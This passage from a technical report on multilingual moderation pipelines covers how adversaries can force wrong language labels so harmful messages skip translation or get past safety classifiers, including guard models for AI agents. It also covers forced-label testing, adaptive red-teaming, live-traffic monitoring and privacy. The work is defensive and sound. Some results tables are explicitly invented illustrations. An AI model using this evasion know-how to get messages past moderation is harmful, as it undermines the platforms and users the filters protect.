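Language is probably not the main reason for the gap. Some of the rules concern obligations such as labelling AI-generated content, which ordinary moderation classifiers are not designed to check. BabelGuard was trained on the same rules, and its larger version received the relevant rule with each message. The small version received no rule and scored 0.85 and 0.70. BabelSafe therefore shows that a classifier can do well on one multilingual test and poorly on another that defines harm differently. It does not isolate the effect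 of writing the texts directly instead of translating them.

### Does dropping the label solve the problem?

Removing the language label prevents skipped translation and translation from the wrong source language, but an adversary can still write in a language the classifier handles badly. Evasion could become easier in languages with very poor coverage, because the adversary no longer needs to mislead a detector.

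Kumar and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence of this weakness. They ran several classifiers on single-language collections of toxic text. The table shows the share of text each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | English | Portuguese | Thai | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 80% | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| DuoGuard | 94% | 74% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% | 54% | 12% | 10% |

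DuoGuard, a small moderation model that Bansal and Mishra list as supporting 29 languages, flagged almost all of the English texts but almost none of the Ukrainian ones. They list Aegis-Defensive as supporting only English, yet it flagged most of the toxic texts in all four languages. An advertised list of languages can therefore overstate or understate what a model handles. The results don't measure false alarms, so Aegis-Defensive may have done well partly by flagging too much.

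Thai and Ukrainian are also languages where the best translation pipeline in *Translate, then Detect* clearly beat direct classification. A builder who replaced that pipeline with DuoGuard would remove the routing errors but would probably miss more harmful messages.

Machine-translated tests can hide such gaps. A translated test uses the translator's vocabulary and spelling, while real users write slang, mix languages or type in Latin letters. If a classifier has also trained on machine translations, the test may look more like the training data than like real messages. Some insults have no English equivalent, so a test translated from English will not contain them.

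A claim that a moderation system covers certain languages is more convincing when it comes with a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each language, measured on messages that speakers of that language wrote and labelled. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless messages in a language, a builder could reliably distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 30% one. Rare insults and dialects would need more messages.

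### Checking both the original and the translation

A pipeline can run a multilingual classifier on the original message and an English classifier on the translation, and flag the message if either classifies it as harmful. Using both helps only with messages that one classifier catches and the other misses.

If the two checks have miss rates *m₁* and *m₂*, the combined miss rate is:

*M* = *m₁m₂* + *ρ*√(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*)*m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

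Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same messages. The same formula gives the share of harmless messages that both checks flag by mistake if their false alarm rates replace their miss rates.

The table assumes that each check misses 30% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones. For simplicity, it uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

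| Correlation | Misses, if either check can flag | False alarms, if either can flag | Misses, if both must flag | False alarms, if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9.8% | 51% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 40.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% | 5% |

If the two checks make errors independently, flagging a message when either check flags it cuts misses from 30% to 9% but almost doubles the false alarms. If they make identical errors, the second check adds expense without changing the results. Requiring both checks to flag a message reduces false alarms, but an adversary then has to defeat only one of them, so it is a poor rule against deliberate misrouting.

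The two checks fail for some different reasons. A wrong label or a refusal by the translator affects only the translated version, while slang that the translator handles correctly may be a problem only for the multilingual classifier. But a language with little training text is likely to be hard for both, and if both classifiers were trained on the same English examples, they will miss some of the same kinds of harmful content. The benefit of using both checks may therefore be smallest in languages with little training text, where a second check is most needed.

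*Translate, then Detect* measures the two approaches separately and never combines them, so it does not show how much their errors overlap. A builder can measure the overlap by running both checks on messages already known to be harmful. Suppose each check misses 60 of 200 messages. If the misses were unrelated, about 18 messages would get past both. If 40 get past both, the combined miss rate is 20%, and the other check would catch a third of the messages each one misses. The builder should count the overlap separately for each language.

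#### What happens when an adversary controls the label

When either check can flag a message, the two together never miss more than the better one would alone. Suppose the translated check misses 30% of harmful messages on the right route and 90% on the wrong one, while the multilingual classifier misses 40% regardless of the label. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 12% normally and 36% when an adversary forces the wrong route. Misrouting still triples the miss rate, but the multilingual classifier keeps it at or below 40% even if the translated check misses everything.

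This protection depends on always running the multilingual check. If the router uses it only for messages labelled non-English, a message wrongly labelled English skips both the translation and the second check. It is safer to let a label add a check but never remove one.

#### Reducing the cost

A pipeline can run both checks at the same time, so the slower one sets the delay. Running the second check only on uncertain cases takes less computation. SingGuard does this within a single model. Its fast mode took 0.43 seconds per message, and its slow mode, which writes out its reasoning, took 7.28 seconds. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first answer has low confidence, averaged 0.67 seconds.

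This approach can fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, particularly in languages with little training data. If it gives a Ukrainian threat a very low score, the second check will never run. A builder can limit this risk by also sending a random sample of confident "safe" verdicts to the second check, and by always running that check in languages where the classifier is known to be weak. The latter measure uses the language label again, but only to add a check.

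To reduce false alarms, the system can send a message flagged by only one check to further review instead of blocking it, as it can when only one part of a message is flagged. In the example with unrelated errors, about 9.5% of harmless messages would have one flag and 0.3% would have two. Reviewing that many messages would be too expensive for a large platform, so the builder would have to set thresholds that flag fewer messages or use the second check less often.

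### Choosing a design

The choice depends first on how well each check works in the platform's languages, then on how long users can wait and how much harm a missed message could do. A forum can sometimes publish a message after a quick check and finish the slower one afterwards. A chatbot can run the slower check while the model prepares its answer, and withhold the answer until the check finishes.

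The table gives starting points. "Good" means that the miss and false alarm rates are acceptable on real messages in that language.

| Language coverage | Delay budget | Cost of a miss | Design to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual classifier is good in every major language | Short | Low or moderate | Multilingual classifier on the original |
| Multilingual classifier and translation are both good | Enough for two checks | High | Check both, and review messages that only one check flags |
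| Multilingual classifier is weak, but translation is good | Enough for translation | Low or moderate | Translate everything, or skip translation only when English is almost certain |
| Multilingual classifier is weak, but translation is good | Short | High | Multilingual check first, then a translated check before the message or answer has any effect; if that is impossible, immediately afterwards |
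| Both are weak | Enough for human review | High | Run both checks and hold messages they can't interpret for a reviewer who knows the language |
| Both are weak | Short | Low or moderate | Run the better check, and rely on user reports and later review for the rest |
| Nearly all traffic is English, and no multilingual classifier is available | Short | Low | Route by detected language, and translate when the label is uncertain |

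## Testing and monitoring for deliberate misrouting

Whatever the pipeline's design, its owner needs to know how many harmful messages pass moderation because of a wrong language label. An ordinary accuracy test can't show this because it combines the language detector's mistakes with those of the translator and the moderation classifier.

### The forced-label comparison

The two-run comparison suggested for X-Guard can isolate the effect of the labels. In full, it has four steps:

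1. Collect harmful and harmless messages, and have speakers confirm the language and correct verdict for each.
2. Run the messages with the detector choosing the labels, as in normal use.
3. Run them again with the correct labels forced at the router, and keep every other component and setting the same.
4. Compare the results message by message.

The harm due to routing is the difference between the two miss rates:

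*G* = *M*(detected labels) − *M*(correct labels)

The same subtraction with false alarm rates gives the extra false alarms. The table shows invented results for 500 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages.

| When the error occurred | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In both runs | 92 | 40 |
| Only with detected labels | 38 | 30 |
| Only with correct labels | 8 | 10 |
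| In neither run | 362 | 920 |

The pipeline misses 130 harmful messages (26%) with detected language labels and 100 (20%) with correct labels, so labeling errors add six percentage points to the miss rate. They also raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The 100 misses that remain with correct labels come from the translator or classifier, so a better detector would not fix them.

Eight harmful messages got through only with the correct label. A wrong label can accidentally help the system catch a message, for example if the classifier is more accurate on the original than on a poor translation. The owner should read these messages individually, because they may reveal a weak translator.

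With these counts, the true increase in the miss rate is probably between 3 and 9 points. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *PolyRoute*, a multilingual test of software that sorts customer support messages, give an approximate formula for the smallest difference that such a paired comparison can reliably detect:

*Smallest difference* = 3.42 × √(*d* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of messages and *d* is the share whose results differ between the runs. The formula assumes a 1% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the example, 46 of the 500 harmful messages had different results, so the smallest detectable difference is about 4.6 points. With only 50 messages in one language and the same share of differences, it would be almost 15 points. Getting a result for each language therefore requires a much larger test set than getting only an overall figure.

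The forced label has no effect if a later component ignores it. A translator set to "auto", for example, may detect the language again. Mixed-language messages need a correct label for each part, because forcing one label on the whole message would recreate the error the test is meant to measure.

#### Separating routing errors from noise

Some classifiers and translators give different answers when run twice on the same input, so the owner should also repeat the detected-label run without changing anything. If 10 of the 500 verdicts change between identical runs, a difference of a few verdicts between the detected-label and correct-label runs is little evidence that the labels affected the verdicts.

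In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used this kind of control to test models that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They changed only the user's request and kept the rest of each test case byte-for-byte identical. They also made a version that differed only in spacing, to see how often verdicts changed for no meaningful reason. They ran the commercially hosted models three times.

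Repeat runs take time and money. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study of English and Farsi chatbot responses, describes three runs for one safety filter but only one for each of the other two, because those two needed more time and memory. An owner with a limited budget could rerun a random sample of a few hundred messages instead of the whole set.

#### Counting messages sent to review

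The comparison should count messages sent to human review separately, because a test that counts only misses can record an improvement even when the system sends more posts to review and flags more harmless ones. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* changed 3,017 English posts into mixed Tamil and English. The share of hateful posts that the system allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, but the share of all posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and the share of harmless posts flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%.

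One classifier in that study sent every post to review. Its decisions never changed between the two versions, so it looked stable even though it had moderated nothing. An owner should therefore look at the error rates and the review rate together.

### Choosing and checking the test messages

The test set should vary the features that affect language detection.

| What to vary | Suggested levels | What the results can show |
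|---|---|---|
| Length | Under 20 characters, 20 to 100, over 100 | Whether short replies reach the right route |
| Language pair | The platform's common pairs, plus closely related languages | Which confusions increase the miss rate |
| Script | The language's usual script, Latin letters, both | Whether the detector and translator handle romanised text |
| Share of each language | About a quarter, half and three-quarters of the words | When the smaller part stops receiving a translation |

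Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three lengths, ten language pairs, three scripts and three shares make 270 combinations, which would need 13,500 harmful messages at 50 each. A more realistic test varies one feature at a time and adds the combinations that are common on the platform. The harmless messages should cover the same combinations, or the test could miss an increase in false alarms for bilingual users.

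Changing a message's language or length can also change its meaning. If a threat becomes a joke in the mixed-language version, a "safe" verdict is correct, but the test would count it as a miss. At least one fluent speaker should confirm that every altered message keeps its meaning and still sounds like something a person would write. A second speaker can check a sample. Speakers checking mixed-language messages need to know both languages.

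In the Tamil-English study, the researchers checked 500 generated pairs by hand and filtered out about a quarter of everything they generated. A test set built without this filtering could contain many invalid messages.

Translating a message back into English is a poor substitute for having a speaker check it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger relied on back-translation for their Swahili and Amharic requests, while people read the requests in the other languages. The method can miss an error if the translator makes the same mistake in both directions. For example, a program might translate "free" as "percuma" for Indonesian readers, who would take it to mean "pointless", and then translate it back as "free", which is its meaning in Malay.

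The people who decide whether a message is harmful should read the original too. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports a survey in which English speakers read translated posts and Mandarin speakers read the same posts in Mandarin. The two groups differed significantly on whether the posts should be allowed.

Speakers can also write the test messages themselves. For *LionGuard 2*, native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil wrote 391 test cases and could mix languages, slang and local names. The cases included toxic messages that the filter should block and borderline ones it should allow. The developers ran all of them through the live filter.

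Only the testing team should be able to read individual messages and results from the finished set, because the set contains harmful text and the results show where the pipeline is weak. Tests should run in a copy of the system that can't publish messages or penalise accounts. The team should also keep the messages out of the training data for the detector and classifier, or later tests will overstate how well they perform.

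### What to log

Finding where routing causes harm requires a log of each step, because the miss rate measures only how much harm it causes. The table gives an invented log for the harmless Spanish sentence "El vaso está en la oficina".

| Field | Detected label | Forced label |
|---|---|---|
| Language label | Portuguese | Spanish |
| Confidence | 0.61 | None, because the tester supplied the label |
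| Route | Translate from Portuguese | Translate from Spanish |
| Translation | "The vase is in the workshop" | "The glass is in the office" |
| Verdict | Safe | Safe |

The verdict is the same in both runs, but the log shows that the text was translated from the wrong source language. The log should also record the version of each component and any error or timeout.

The logged translation should show any cuts the pipeline made before classification, because these can affect languages differently. The TikTok classifier audited in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* read only the first 64 word pieces of the text taken from each clip. The median English clip kept 76% of its text and the median Vietnamese clip only 57%, partly because the software split Vietnamese into more pieces. The audit did not show that this changed any verdicts. But if a moderation pipeline has a similar limit, the harmful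 part of a long message may never reach the classifier, whatever language label the message has.

Logs from the early steps also provide more evidence than the verdicts. An owner can check the language label on every message, but can measure misses only on harmful messages and false alarms only on harmless ones. Only 12 of the TikTok clips without a confident language label were harmless. The system wrongly flagged two of them, so the true false alarm rate for that group could be between about 5% and 45%. An owner can often find a routing fault in the labels long before seeing enough wrong verdicts to confirm its effect.

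### Why random tests do not limit an adversary

Suppose an owner tests 300 randomly chosen harmful messages and none gets through. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The owner can reasonably conclude that the miss rate is below about 1% for messages like those in the sample, but cannot assume the same for an adversary's messages, which are not chosen at random from that sample.

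Suppose the pipeline always fails on a kind of message that makes up one in 10,000 harmful messages. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one, and a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance. Someone who discovers the weakness can use it every time. The 1% limit would be correct for ordinary traffic but would give almost no information about that person's success rate.

#### Testing the worst label

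The owner can estimate the damage from a forced error without finding text that causes one. In a third run, the tester gives every non-English harmful message the wrong label, usually "English". Suppose the pipeline from the earlier example then misses 410 of the 500 messages, or 82%, compared with 20% under correct labels. Skipped translation could then do great harm, even if it rarely happens by accident.

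The same run can test a remedy, such as adding a multilingual check. If the check reduces the misses to 205, or 41%, that protection doesn't depend on guessing how an adversary would mislead the detector. The result is still an estimate, because a real adversary has to change the message to change its label, and that change might make the harm easier or harder for the classifier to recognise. If the pipeline has several weak routes, the tester can repeat the run with other wrong labels.

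#### Adaptive testing

In adaptive testing, a team uses the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next, as an adversary would. This can find failures that a fixed set of tests misses. The team needs written permission from the pipeline's owner, and the permission should state the systems and languages covered, the time allowed and who may see the results. The team should include speakers of those languages and work in an isolated copy of the pipeline.

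Much of this work needs no harmful text. The team can use harmless sentences to look for labelling errors, and use the access-controlled set only to measure how those errors affect moderation. It can work with the same limited feedback as a user to estimate how difficult an attack would be, or with full logs to find weaknesses faster. The team should report which approach it used and how much time it spent.

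When the team finds a failure, the builder should fix the routing, not just block the message that exposed it. A rule against one wording would miss similar messages and might catch innocent users. The team can then test the fix on new messages, including ordinary code-switching. Finding no failures in two weeks is encouraging, but a more skilled or patient adversary might still succeed.

### Direct evidence

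The closest direct evidence comes from speech recognition. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj tested Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Its multilingual versions label the language of a recording and use that label to transcribe it, much as a translate-then-moderate pipeline uses a language label to translate text.

The researchers took 100 recorded sentences in each of seven languages and added very faint noise designed to make the detector return English, Tagalog or Serbian. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds many words.

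The error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which had little training data, and could reach 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. For English and Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. Transcripts in the languages with little data were mostly a meaningless mixture of the real language and the false one.

The noise itself might have caused some of these errors. But the error rate did not rise when the real and target languages were both English, which suggests that the wrong label caused most of the errors. Transcribing the altered recordings with the correct language forced would have been a stronger test.

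The study also shows that tests with random noise can be misleading. A Whisper model made far fewer errors than an older system of similar size under random noise, but about as many under noise designed to cause errors.

These results may not apply to text. An attacker can change audio in ways that people barely hear, but changing text means replacing or adding characters, which a reader may notice. The researchers had full access to Whisper's internal calculations, which users of a moderation service normally lack. They also measured transcription rather than moderation, so the effect on a harm classifier is unknown. Some translation systems rely more on the text than on the language label, so a false label may affect them less than it affected Whisper.

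A search of research papers and the web found no published end-to-end test of deliberate misrouting in a text moderation pipeline, and no documented incident. The search did not cover news archives, so it may have missed a reported case. Incidents may also go unrecognised, because a deliberately misrouted message looks like any other message that moderation missed unless the system's owner has logged the language label. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

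The closest comparison for text is Khan and Kumar's test of a router that sends support messages to either an English or a multilingual model. The router sent 9 of 28 Turkish messages to the English model. Both models chose the right department for all nine, so the misrouting did no harm in this sample, but with only nine messages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 28%. An automatic check also suggested that two messages labeled Turkish were in English, so the router may have been right about them. An LLM wrote the messages, and no native speaker reviewed them.

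The known problems on large platforms involve ordinary routing and translation. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* recommended sending potentially violating Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect and region. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* later called Meta's response to BSR's recommendations insufficient, although Meta claimed to have improved its routing of Arabic and Hebrew posts. The Facebook survey cites a leaked document describing machine translation for English-speaking reviewers. None of these accounts describes a user deliberately causing a wrong label.

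### Monitoring live traffic

Monitoring can reveal weaknesses that the test set missed. None of the signals below proves intent, and each has common innocent explanations.

| Signal | Why it matters | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in the share of messages with one label | Users may have found a weak route | A news event, new users or a detector update |
| A label that doesn't fit the script | The detector may have used only part of the message | Romanised text, foreign names or quotations |
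| Two detectors that disagree | The text gives weak or mixed evidence of its language | Short replies, code-switching or closely related languages |
| Many near-identical messages from one account | Someone may be testing the filter | Correcting typos, resending after an error or copying a greeting |

#### Shifts in labels

Suppose a Tamil forum receives 5,000 messages a day, and the detector normally labels 100 of them Indonesian. Random variation would usually keep the count between about 80 and 120, so a count of 160 would be worth investigating. Real counts vary more because messages in one conversation resemble each other, so counts from the same weekday in earlier weeks give a more realistic normal range.

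The owner should track the number of abstentions and fallback messages as well as the labels. A drop in messages labelled English may be as informative as a rise, because it could mean that an updated detector is now sending English messages to the translator.

#### Conflicts between labels, scripts and detectors

A script check can't distinguish between languages that share an alphabet, so it would have caught none of the nine Turkish messages in Khan and Kumar's test.

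A second detector can catch some of these errors, but Ojo and colleagues reported uneven scores on tweets, which suggests that detectors would often disagree about harmless messages too. The owner should first measure how often the chosen detectors disagree for each language and message length. When detectors disagree, the system can then add a translation or a multilingual check without delaying the message for human review.

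#### Repeated messages

The owner can find near-identical messages by comparing their character sequences. Khan and Kumar used five-character sequences to look for overlap between their test and training texts. The similarity of two messages is:

*J* = *shared sequences* / *all different sequences in either message*

"El vaso está en la oficina" and "El vaso está en la cocina" ("The glass is in the kitchen") share 15 of their 28 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.54. Changing one word lowers the similarity much less in a long message, so short messages need a lower threshold. The measure doesn't detect paraphrases or translations, which may have few sequences in common.

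Repetition is a stronger signal if the label or verdict also changes between versions. Even then, the user may be rewriting a harmless message that the filter wrongly blocked. Clearly explaining the block and offering an appeal would reduce this kind of repetition.

#### Responding to a signal

Monitoring signals are too unreliable to justify penalties. Suppose 100 of a million accounts deliberately misroute messages, and a signal flags 80 of them along with 1% of the other accounts. That 1% is about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

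A better response is to run more checks on the flagged messages and judge them by their content. If messages from several accounts reach the same weak route, the owner can investigate the route without deciding what each user intended.

### Privacy

Language logs can reveal where someone comes from or which community they belong to. Combined with message text and account names, they could also expose private conversations. The owner can limit these risks by keeping daily totals for each label and deleting most message text after a short period. Investigators may need some messages for longer, but they rarely need a permanent language history for every user.

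Checks for repeated messages can use hashes of the character sequences instead of the original text. This reduces the risk from a leak, but someone could still guess a short message and check whether its hash matches. The owner should therefore delete the hashes too, and limit access to them until then.

Messages from live traffic are useful in the test set because they show what people really write. Before adding a message, the owner should remove names and other identifying details, then have a speaker of the language confirm that its meaning hasn't changed. Users should know that the platform may use their messages for testing.

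### Retesting after changes

A change to any component can alter the whole pipeline's results. For example, a new detector may send more messages to a weak translator, or a new classifier may make an old routing error more harmful. Changes to thresholds, language codes, default settings and the region that processes the data also require a new test.

The same model can behave differently on different hosts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran one model on a managed service and on their own deployment, and the verdicts agreed 98% of the time. Moving a classifier to another host should therefore count as a change.

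After every update, the owner can run a small set of harmless messages to confirm that each route still works, then repeat the forced-label comparison before the new version handles live messages. Commercial services may update a model without the customer doing anything, so the owner should also run the small set on a regular schedule. Keeping some messages unchanged makes the results comparable over time, and adding new ones shows whether the pipeline has improved beyond the examples its builders already know.
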